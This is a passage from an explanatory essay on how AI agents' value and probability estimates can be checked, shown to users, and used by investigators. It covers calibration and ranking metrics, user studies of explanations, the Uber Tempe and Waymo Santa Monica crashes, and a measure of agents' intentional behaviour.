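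Nobody can replay a moment on the road to see what would have happened if the car had acted differently. If a car brakes because it estimates a 20% chance of hitting a pedestrian and then hits nobody, the outcome doesn't show whether the estimate was right, because braking removed the danger. A simulation can play out the rejected trajectory, but it has to assume how everyone else would have behaved. Waymo's disputed estimate of how a human driver would have fared in one of its crashes has the same problem.

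### What an error leaves standing

"AlphaGo's value network gave about 70% at move 79" reports what the program computed, so it is true even if the 70% was wrong. The same is true of the statement that KataGo left its ring of stones in danger because it estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, provided that a test shows the estimate influenced the move.

The claim that the choice was good, by contrast, holds only if the estimate was accurate enough that correcting its error wouldn't have changed the decision. The estimate in the lorry example was not that accurate.

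Whether it was reasonable to rely on a win probability depends on what was known at the time. Before the ring attack was known, a player could defend trusting KataGo's 99% because KataGo had beaten nearly everyone. After the attack became public, that trust would be harder to defend in a game against a stranger.

Barkan and colleagues tested how language models act on their own wrong estimates by offering them a series of nine coding contracts, chosen so that each model could solve only about half of them. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. A contract with success probability *p* is worth 2*p* − 1 dollars on average, so a model maximising only its profit should accept if *p* is above one half. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high. The explanation "It accepted because it expected to succeed"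 would fit such a model's behaviour even though the decision would be a poor one.

### Right order, wrong level

An error that shifts the value of every option equally does not change the agent's choice. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that if all action values were uniformly higher, the agent would have the same preferences and should perform no worse. A contributor to Spight's thread made a similar argument for Go. He wrote that even if win rates are inaccurate as percentages, their order should be reasonably good, because the program's strength depends on it. This argument is persuasive for a program that compares its moves by value and beats strong opponents, but weaker for a critic that only helps in training, since the critics in the VinePPO tests ranked steps hardly better than chance.

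Li and colleagues measured how well agents' forecasts ranked their attempts separately from how closely the forecasts matched actual success rates. They measured ranking with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. At the end of an attempt, the agents averaged an AUROC of 0.85, but their calibration error was 0.34. Their confidence was therefore useful for finding the attempts most likely to have failed, but unreliable for estimating how many had failed. Correcting the forecasts without changing their order would leave the AUROC unchanged.

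Rules with a fixed threshold do depend on the absolute level of the estimates. If all AlphaGo's estimates were 8 percentage points too high, it would choose the same moves, but because it resigns when its estimate falls below 10%, it would play on until its true chance fell below 2%. Similarly, if the Munich planner's risk estimates were all half the true values, its maximum acceptable risk would let through trajectories with up to twice the permitted risk.

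Over the nine contracts in Barkan and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 3.5 reduced the share it accepted to about half, and its profits rose. Its ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones did not improve, so the gain came from a better threshold for accepting contracts. GPT-4.1 continued to accept too many contracts and made almost no profit.

Trade-offs also depend on the size of the estimates. Suppose a planner adds a risk penalty and a delay penalty for each trajectory and picks the lowest total. The fast trajectory has a risk penalty of 4 and no delay, for a total of 4. The slow one has a risk penalty of 2 and a delay penalty of 1.5, for a total of 3.5, so the planner picks it. If the planner underestimates both risks by half, the totals become 2 and 2.5, and it picks the fast trajectory. It still ranks the two risks correctly, but it gives them too little weight against the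 delay.

When outcomes depend on chance, errors in an agent's value estimates can lead it to choose the worse action even if it ranks positions correctly and has only one goal. Suppose one action leads for certain to a position with a 60% chance of winning, and another leads with equal odds to a position with a 90% chance or one with a 20% chance, an average of 55%. An agent that estimates these three chances at 62%, 98% and 30% ranks the positions correctly, but it values the second action at 64% and chooses it. A developer who checks only how the agent ranks positions would miss this error.

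The opposite failure is a forecaster whose estimates are right on average but don't rank likely wins above likely losses. A program that reports 50% in every position is perfectly calibrated if it wins half its games, but that number can't explain its decisions. In two of Hathidara's training runs, the agent never learned to state its confidence in a form the software could read. The software records 50% when it can't find a number, so the AUROC was exactly 0.5.

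Recalibration can produce nearly the same result. Kaddour and colleagues passed GPT's forecasts for finished repairs through a fitted curve, which reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Such a curve corrects the overall level of the forecasts without adding information about individual repairs. The AUROC of the original forecasts was only 0.58, so the corrected ones would still barely distinguish good repairs from bad.

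The Brier score penalises both faults, but it needs a baseline for comparison. In Suvarna and colleagues' test, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, much better than the small models' 0.30 and 0.40. Yet forecasting its overall success rate, 73%, for every task would have scored about 0.20. Doing the same with each small model's own success rate would have improved on that model's score by more.

Even a good AUROC may come from telling easy tasks from hard ones. As with the VinePPO critics, that ability doesn't help to explain a choice between two actions. After training, Hathidara's agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling successful attempts at the same task from failed ones. In some tests, a simple formula based on how far the attempt had got and how much the agent had written predicted success as well as the trained confidence did.

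## What people learn from being shown the numbers

A value estimate can be accurate and drive an agent's decision but still be useless to the person who reads it. Since 2019, researchers have shown such numbers to test users and measured whether they like the explanation, understand the agent better, can predict its next action, and act differently. Non-experts clearly prefer a percentage to a raw Q-value. There is less evidence that numbers help them judge an agent, and most of it comes from displays that tie each number to something a person can recognise, such as a destroyed fort or a stopped car.

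### Why people prefer percentages

Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues proposed turning Q-values into chances of success, and two years later Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on the public in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*. They recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and excluded the fifth who rushed through the survey in under five minutes. The remaining 183 each saw eight robot actions in four settings, from a grid-shaped island to a real robot walking to a table.

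After each action, the robot answered a question about it. On the island, for example, it explained that it had moved east because that had a Q-value of −0.411, or because that gave it a 65.6% probability of reaching the goal. The survey picked one of the two versions at random, and participants rated its usefulness from 0 to 10. The average ratings depended heavily on how much people said they knew about machine learning:

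| | Q-value | Probability of success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Non-experts, robot cites one action | 1.38 | 7.25 |
| Non-experts, robot compares two actions | 2.50 | 7.88 |
| Experts, robot cites one action | 7.41 | 8.58 |
| Experts, robot compares two actions | 7.26 | 8.15 |

The non-experts were the 84 people who rated their own knowledge at 2 out of 10 or lower, and the experts were the 22 who rated it at 8 or higher. The published significance tests compare each set of ratings with the middle of the scale, not Q-values with percentages, but a gap of more than five points among 84 people is large enough to be convincing without a direct test.

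However, the trial compared the percentage with a raw value, which is hard to interpret. A value of −0.411 could even be read as a reason not to go east. The trial shows that people want the number translated, but not that they would prefer a percentage to a reason in words, such as "the western route leads to an exit".

The non-experts also seem to prefer contrastive explanations, which is consistent with Miller's review. But each robot action came with only one kind of question, so the contrastive explanations concerned different actions from the others. One of them compared a 100% chance of reaching the table with a 0% chance, and people may have liked it because the difference was so large. The trial's design makes it impossible to separate the effect of the contrast from the effect of the particular figures.

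The trial's main limitation is that it measured only how useful people thought the explanations were. Participants looked at pictures and watched videos but did not apply what they learned. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to test comprehension and trust later.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

An earlier experiment at Oregon State University did test comprehension. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues had 124 people follow an agent through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 78% of the participants had played at least ten hours of similar games. At each decision, the agent had to attack an object in one of the map's four quadrants. Participants guessed which one, then saw what the agent did.

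A control group saw nothing more. A second group also saw reward bars, which split the agent's expected score for each action into six kinds of consequence, such as damage to a friendly fort. A third group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the map that most affect the agent's estimates, and a fourth saw both. At the end, everyone described in their own words how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

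Only the group with both kinds of explanation did significantly better than the control group (*p* = 0.005). When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, the bars also made a significant difference (*p* = 0.012). That comparison includes the group with both explanations, though, so it doesn't show that the bars alone would have been enough. The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (*p* = 0.086).

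People learned different things from reward bars and saliency maps. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

The bars also revealed a fault in the agent's estimates. They often showed large expected losses from damage to friendly forts, even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent never seemed to attack a friendly fort when it had another option. The losses were exaggerated because the agent had learned its values while it still took some actions at random, including attacks on its own side, and the values still included the expected damage from such attacks after the random actions had stopped. Only eight people in the experiment noticed the exaggeration, and all eight had seen the bars.

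Understanding the agent did not reliably help people predict it. Participants predicted each decision before seeing its explanation, so the bars and maps could help only through what people had learned from earlier decisions. None of the groups improved over the 14 decisions. At two of them, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. At one of these, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. At another decision, 77% of participants wrongly expected the agent to attack an enemy tank. Of the 19 people Anderson and colleagues count as correct on that decision, 68% had seen reward bars, but with so few people this could easily be chance.

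For three of the decisions, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. One participant in the control group correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to combine the agent's health, which objects were friendly, and a supposed preference for healthy enemies, and predicted incorrectly. People with both explanations also ran out of time more often, 17 times compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

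The highest-scoring description shows that someone can describe the agent well and still predict its actions poorly. Its writer had seen both displays and had worked out that the agent expected to gain from its own destruction, because staying alive might force it to attack its allies. But the writer also concluded that the agent always attacked the largest base with the most health, which gives the wrong prediction whenever the agent didn't attack the strongest of several similar enemies. The scoring gave most of the credit for naming the agent's basic concerns and deducted only a little for errors, so a description could score well even if its rule was wrong.

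Written explanations may help people predict an agent's behavior better than bar charts do. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) compared written explanations with other standard types. If a user expects a robot to go up around a wall and it goes down instead, the paper's method compares the two routes and explains that the upper one passes close to some stairs, where the robot might fall. People who read such explanations were better at predicting what the agent would do. They also found the explanations more understandable, satisfying, complete, useful and accurate.

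The sentences rest on numbers that the user never sees. For each source of reward or penalty *c*, a separate model learns an influence value alongside the agent:

$$U_c(s,a) = |r^c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a')$$

Here *r*<sup>c</sup> is the reward or penalty from that source alone. Because the formula drops the minus sign, the model for stairs counts a fall as a reward and estimates how soon the robot could reach it. If a fall costs 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, a step onto the stairs has an influence of 10. A step that could lead there on the fifth move at the earliest has an influence of about 6.6, even if the robot would never go near the stairs.

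The influence therefore measures how close the danger is, not the robot's estimate of how likely it is to fall. The robot also doesn't use these models to choose its actions. Alabdulkarim and colleagues argue that the explanations are still highly faithful because the models learn from the same experience as the agent. But users' better predictions can't confirm this, because the rule "it keeps away from stairs" would predict the robot's behavior well whatever computation keeps it away.

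### Predictions that a single round can refute

Deciding whether to rely on an agent differs from predicting what it will do. *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020), by the Oregon State group, examined that decision. The group adapted the after-action review, a procedure that the US Army devised in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from exercises. Eleven students who knew strategy games but had never taken an AI class reviewed an agent playing a custom game in StarCraft II.

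The review repeats the same steps every few rounds. The student says what should happen next, watches the rounds, and explains what happened and why. The student sees the agent's own explanation only after this, and then answers the most important question, which is whether they would let the AI make these decisions on their behalf.

The agent's explanation was a diagram of its search tree. It showed the four best actions for each side, an estimated win probability for each, and the positions the agent expected to follow. At decision 22, for example, the diagram showed that the agent had about a 16% estimated chance of winning and which buildings the agent expected on the board at decision 23.

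One more round could hardly refute the 16%, because a single loss is weak evidence about calibration, but it could immediately refute the prediction about buildings. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) report in an expanded article, *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, that participants used the tree to show that the agent's predictions were wrong. Participants also said the procedure helped them organise their thoughts and think logically about the agent.

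The expanded article adds a second study, which comes close to comparing values shown alone with values shown alongside the future the agent predicts. Some explanations showed the search tree, while others showed only a value for each action considered, which is all an agent without search could report. Both versions came from the same agent, so its moves were identical and only the display differed. Participants found the false predictions when shown the search tree, as one would expect, since a list of action values contains no predictions to check against the next round.

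A wrong prediction does not necessarily mean that the move was bad, however, because the agent predicts the next position by assuming that the opponent will also pick a strong action. If the opponent blunders, the predicted buildings will be wrong, but the agent's move may have been right and its 16% estimate too pessimistic. Both studies were qualitative. They show that people can catch false predictions this way, but not how often they do or whether they make better decisions about relying on the agent.

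### The car that stopped for a cyclist

The best evidence that an explanation can change what a person does comes from a study with a real car, and the explanation contained no value estimates. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) used an experimental planner from the robotaxi company Motional, trained on 80 hours of human driving. The planner scores each candidate trajectory by how closely it resembles what a human would do, then picks the highest-scoring one. If the car braked, a safety driver who saw the winning score would learn only that braking was rated the most human-like option.

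The team therefore replaced the last layer of the network with two new ones. The first assigns probabilities to named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and the second computes the trajectory scores only from those concepts. They call the result CW-Net, short for concept-wrapper network. A final version of the study appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. In simulation, the planner with CW-Net drove as well as the original, differing by less than 1% on every measure.

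An experienced safety driver then tested the car on a closed course, with the concept probabilities shown as percentages on the dashboard. In three situations, the driver corrected their explanation of the car's behavior after seeing the display.

The car kept stopping near a pick-up zone, and the driver blamed the zone. The display showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle". When the driver manually moved the car away from the parked cars, the probability fell and the car set off again.

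At another spot, the car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The probability for "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with almost the same pattern of probabilities. The display had correctly shown that the car mistakenly perceived a stopped vehicle.

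In the third situation, which involved a cyclist, the car stopped safely every time, but the probability for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. The driver had assumed the car was stopping because it had detected the cyclist, according to MIT's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. As the driver became aware of the low probability, they started the self-driving mode from lower and lower speeds.

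A later analysis showed that the driver was right to be cautious. The car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit them. A separate, rule-based safety system had overruled the planner and stopped the car. The planner had failed in every test, but a record of safe stops would have given the driver more confidence after each one.

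The cyclist case also shows the limits of what Kenny and colleagues call a causally faithful explanation. CW-Net is faithful to the planner, because the planner's scores depend only on the concepts. But it could not explain why the car stopped, because the planner did not stop it. The display only gave the driver a reason to doubt the obvious explanation, and it took further analysis to find the real one. The display also doesn't explain why the planner chose one trajectory over another, because it shows the concepts only for the chosen trajectory, and the choice depends on how they differ from those of the rejected ones.

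CW-Net's concepts are also often wrong. On driving data it had not seen in training, its mean accuracy in the 2024 version was 54% and its precision was 23%, so most of the concepts it reported did not match the labels in the data. A driver who reads "close to cyclist: 1%" needs to know whether the planner is ignoring a cyclist or there is no cyclist, and in this case could check by looking out of the window.

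The trial was small, and the safety driver, who had a researcher and an engineer in the car, may have become more careful for other reasons as the tests went on. Kenny and colleagues therefore ran an online study in which 120 people followed the same three situations. Half saw CW-Net's explanations and half saw generic ones. Everyone then rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Those who saw CW-Net's explanations agreed much less, averaging 3.37 against 5.46 for the other group.

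That is a large difference, but it measures whether people changed their minds about one stated belief, which is easier than predicting what a car will do. MIT goes further in its account of the *Nature* version, reporting that people became significantly better at predicting the vehicle in larger online studies based on situations recorded in Las Vegas. Tomov (2026) adds in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, written for Motional, that the team also collected data on public roads around the city.

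The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) points out that researchers still have to show that the information arrives early enough for people to intervene reliably. The safety driver grew more cautious over a series of tests, not in the seconds before a collision. Timing matters much less for engineers who test a planner or review its drives afterwards.

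### Whether people would notice a wrong number

CW-Net's display rightly made the driver trust the planner less. A high percentage could instead make people trust an agent too much, but none of the results above measures that directly. A direct test would show some participants a deliberately inflated probability and check whether they rely on the agent more than they should. The trials run so far offer some hints.

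The robot arm in the Mechanical Turk survey explained its actions with three percentages: 38.4% for moving left, 60.8% for grabbing an object and 55.1% for moving right. The conversion formula for Q-values reproduces the first two figures if the total reward is about 2.8, but then gives about 47% for moving right. The figures may be averages over several training runs, which could explain the mismatch. Either way, participants had no way to notice it, and they would presumably have found 47% as useful as 55%.

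The ratings also hint that people respond to good odds. Where the robot compared two actions by their chances of success, the test statistic, which measures how far the ratings lay above the middle of the scale relative to their spread, rose with the percentage for the chosen action:

| Chance of success for the chosen action | Test statistic |
|---:|---:|
| 60.8% | 4.8 |
| 73.6% | 14.8 |
| 95.8% | 24.4 |
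| 100% | 24.8 |

An explanation that gives the robot a 60.8% chance of success is as informative as one that gives it 95.8%. If people rate the second higher, they may be rating the robot's prospects rather than the explanation. The evidence for this is weak, because there were only four cases and the pattern did not appear where the robot cited a single action. But a designer who chose explanations by how much users liked them would have an incentive to let the percentages rise.

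The Oregon State experiment came closest to testing how people respond to wrong numbers, because throughout it the reward bars overstated the danger of the agent hitting its own forts. Eight people identified the error. The others may have distrusted the bars without saying so, but the result suggests that most people won't find an error in a value estimate just because they can see its parts, even with up to eight minutes for each decision.

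CW-Net's online study leaves a similar gap. The explanations were correct but contradicted the driver's belief, and people's views shifted towards them. A third group, given explanations that were just as specific but false, would have shown whether people had weighed the evidence or just believed the display. In the car, by contrast, the driver could test the explanation by moving the car or removing the cone.

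To decide how far to trust an agent, people may need a different number, which is how often it is right. Dodge and colleagues cite Kocielnik and colleagues' finding that simply adding a gauge helped people estimate a system's accuracy.

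## Using estimates to investigate and justify crashes

Crash investigators can check an agent's estimates against far more evidence than a driver can. They can go through the log moment by moment, compare it with video and brake data, and ask the company how the software was meant to work. The most detailed public example involves an Uber test car that hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traces the crash through the car's records.

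The published log contains predictions of what each object was and where it would go next. An estimate of collision probability or injury would use these predictions, but the log contains no such estimate.

### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The car was travelling in the right-hand lane, where the limit was 45 mph, and the woman came from the left at a point with no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path | Car's response |
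|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
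| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm, plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

To predict a path, the software combined an object's past positions with a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of driving along that lane. An unknown object got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so each time it relabeled the woman, it lost the evidence that she was walking. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the label still led to a wrong prediction, because vehicles and bicycles usually travel along a lane, not across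 it.

The reason the car did not brake therefore changed from moment to moment. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, no predicted path crossed the car's own. For the next 0.3 seconds, the car planned to pass her on the right. Then her predicted path filled the lane, and a rule that Uber called action suppression held back the brakes for one second so that the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. After that second, the software could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. It was designed to brake hard only to prevent a crash, not to make one less severe, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown.

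In the last few seconds, the car slowed from 44.6 to 40.5 mph for a right turn at the next junction, following a plan it had made 3.6 seconds before impact. Someone who had only the speeds could easily mistake this for a late reaction to the woman.

The video is misleading in a different way. The woman becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, although the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before it. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that a person could see considerably better there than the video suggests.

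The log also shows roughly when the car lost its chance to avoid her. By the logged speeds, it was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly braking could build up, but the car could still have stopped in about 42 metres, so a correct prediction at that moment would have been enough. At 1.2 seconds before the crash, about 22 metres remained. The Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. That leaves almost no time for the brakes to respond, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly than at 39 mph. By the end of the second in which the software suppressed braking, less than four metres remained.

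A single risk figure, probability multiplied by harm, would have explained much less. It would presumably have stayed near zero and then jumped in the last second and a half. An investigator would have learned from it that the software predicted no collision, but not that the software discarded a person's past positions when it changed their label. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when the label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if it can't prevent the collision.

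### Causes outside the log

According to the log, the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. The NTSB attributed this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk, because the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could sometimes predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it had continuously recognised that person as a pedestrian.

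The logs could not show why the designers had left this gap. The NTSB looked for the reason within the company and found that Uber's test division had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks and lacked staff with a background in safety management.

Uber also gave the reason for the suppressed second, saying it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. Such a delay involves a value judgement. If 999 of 1,000 alarms are false, the delay prevents 999 needless emergency manoeuvres but loses one second in the one real emergency. A perfect record of the alarms could establish those numbers, but somebody would still have to decide whether the trade-off was acceptable.

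Uber relied on the human operator to cover these gaps. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet recorded no input from her during the last 19 minutes, and her phone records show that she was streaming a television programme. The inward-facing camera recorded her looking down for about five of the last six seconds. The records thus corrected the operator's after-the-fact explanation as well as the machine's.

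The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risk poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively and failing to deal with their complacency. It also listed the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. Someone who examined only the driving software would have found several faults but missed the probable cause.

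The NTSB's job is to establish how a crash happened and how to prevent the next one. It doesn't assign blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### What a car has to remember

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, posed the general question as the "Molly problem". A girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when an unoccupied self-driving car hits her, with no witnesses. An ITU group asked the public what the car's software should be able to recall. Large majorities expected it to recall when it detected Molly, whether it detected her as a human, when it recognised the risk of a collision and what it did in response.

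The Tempe log contains the answers to all of these questions. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a person. It identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, delayed braking for a second and then sounded an alarm.

Investigators could answer these questions because Uber was testing the software, recorded almost everything and gave the NTSB the data. International rules have required far less. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep their lane automatically, requires a time-stamped record of events such as switching the system on or off, asking the driver to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre and detecting a collision. It doesn't require a record of how the system labelled other road users or predicted their paths. Such a record from Tempe would have shown that the system was on, that the operator took the wheel at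 the last moment and that a collision followed. The Volvo's factory-fitted recorders would have added 8 to 15 seconds of data on the car's own movements. Neither source would have shown that the software had classified a woman variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo hit a 9-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Here the argument was about whether the car had driven well. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* reports that the girl suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV, and that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, and said the difference demonstrated its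 system's "material safety benefit".

The girl reported minor injuries. Firefighters evaluated and released her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes the scene in more detail. At about 8:30 a.m., the car dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school and turned left. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked towards its front and ran into the road between it and the large SUV ahead. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

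The NTSB confirms the 17 mph and the braking but gives no speed at impact. The official crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists 6 mph, but Waymo wrote that report too, so it isn't independent confirmation. The Robot Report points out that the 14 mph claim is hard to verify because Waymo released no video.

### The attentive driver and the careful driver

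Waymo's statement doesn't name its model. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the engineer Phil Koopman connects the argument with Waymo's NIEON model. NIEON stands for "Non-Impaired, with Eyes always on the cONflict". The modeled driver still needs time to perceive a hazard and respond. The model starts when the hazard comes into view and calculates whether this driver would avoid the crash and, if not, how fast the car would be going when it hit.

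A small difference in response time can explain the whole gap between 14 and 6 mph. Suppose both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph then takes 1.3 metres, and slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres. The Waymo would have started braking 2.3 metres earlier, which at 17 mph is 0.3 seconds. A computer could quite plausibly react that much faster than a person. The difference in impact speed matters for a child, because the car would have more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6.

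Koopman objects that the model leaves out whether the car should have been more cautious before the girl became visible. He doesn't dispute that the car reacted quickly, but he argues that avoiding crashes takes more than fast reactions. He thinks the car should be compared with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the risks of the situation. Near a school at drop-off time, a child running out from among stopped vehicles is an ordinary event that such a driver would expect.

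His objection changes the numbers considerably. Suppose the attentive driver in Waymo's comparison takes 0.9 seconds to begin braking. For that driver to hit the girl at 14 mph, she must have come into view when the car was about 8.2 metres away. An ordinary driver with the same reaction time who had already slowed to 12 mph would travel 4.8 metres before braking and another 2.1 while braking. That driver would have stopped more than a metre short of her, a better result than the Waymo's.

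The Waymo itself would not have had to drive much more slowly. For a given strength of braking, the distance a car needs depends on the difference between the squares of its speeds:

$$17^2 - 6^2 = 253, \qquad 15^2 - 0^2 = 225$$

Stopping from 15 mph therefore takes less distance than slowing from 17 to 6. If the car had been doing 15 mph when it detected the girl, and had reacted and braked in the same way, it would have stopped before reaching her. This calculation assumes that the car would have been at the same place when she came into view, but a slower car would have arrived later, and she might have crossed ahead of it.

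None of this shows that the car broke the 15 mph limit. It could have left the slower zone at 15 mph and gently accelerated to 17 before it braked. But even a legal speed could have been careless beside a queue of cars with children getting out.

Koopman wrote before the NTSB published its facts, one of which weakens his case. He contrasts the careful human with a robot that drives obliviously at the posted limit, but this car was 8 mph below the limit. It may have been driving slowly because of the children, or because it was still speeding up after its turn only a few car lengths earlier. Waymo could help settle the question by publishing the car's target speed and any allowance its planner made for people hidden behind the queue.

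NHTSA, the US road safety agency, is asking a question close to Koopman's. On 28 January it opened an investigation with the document *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. The investigation also covers how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Highway Patrol also reviewed the incident with Waymo, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

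Neither federal agency is known to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB's preliminary text lists facts, describes them as subject to change and leaves the probable cause open. In early September 2026 it was still the only text on the agency's page about the crash. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) reported in March that the NTSB had found the car's behaviour not to be reckless, but the preliminary text contains no such finding. A later Reuters report, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions NHTSA's investigation of the Santa Monica crash but gives no outcome.

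### Figures from before and after the crash

Waymo's statement lists 17, 6 and 14 mph together, but only the first two figures describe what the car did. The 14 mph figure comes from a model of a hypothetical driver, so it can't explain any of the car's actions.

The Tempe investigation also included a model of this kind. The test car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

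| Figure | Source | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe: "along the next lane" | Software's prediction, logged before impact | Why the car kept going |
| Tempe: no collision in 17 of 20 cases | Volvo's simulation, after the crash | Whether another system could have prevented it |
| Santa Monica: 17 mph, then under 6 mph | Waymo's account of the car's speed | What the car did |
| Santa Monica: 14 mph | Waymo's model of a human driver | Whether the car reacted faster than a person |
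| Santa Monica: risk of a hidden child | Unpublished, if the car estimated it | Whether the car allowed for one |

Both simulations favour the company that ran them. The NTSB published Volvo's main assumptions, so readers can judge that result. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, which is generous for a crash at night, and that the woman walked in a straight line at a constant speed. To judge the Santa Monica simulation in the same way, an outsider would want to know the modelled driver's response time, braking strength, and speed before the girl appeared.

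A model run after a crash can still be good evidence about whether a decision was acceptable, since even an accurate log can record a bad estimate. But the people who run the model already know that a child ran out, from which car and at what moment. They can use that knowledge to choose the starting point, the driver and the comparison, and two companies with different interests could choose differently even if all their calculations were correct.

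### Measuring whether an agent worked towards a collision

A harder accusation than carelessness is that an agent behaved as if it meant to cause the harm. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a way to test this from the outside. They use "intention" in a narrow sense, for the state of the world that an agent plans towards. An analyst builds a model of the situation and computes three probabilities of the outcome: the one under the agent's own policy, and the lowest and highest that any policy in a comparison set could achieve. The intention quotient places the agent between the two extremes, and the scope of agency is the distance between them:

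$$\rho = \frac{P_{\pi} - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}, \qquad \sigma = P_{\max} - P_{\min}$$

Suppose the best available driving has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian, the worst has a 30% chance, and the car's policy has a 25% chance. The quotient is (25 − 10)/(30 − 10) = 0.75, so the car is much closer to the worst driving than the best. But the scope is only 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, so the car had little influence on the result, and a high quotient is then weak evidence of what it was planning towards.

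For a sequence of moments, the method averages the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the agent had more influence. In Tempe, the scope would have been large 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car could easily have stopped, and close to zero when the alarm sounded. An analysis that began with the alarm would cover only moments when the car's decisions could barely affect the outcome.

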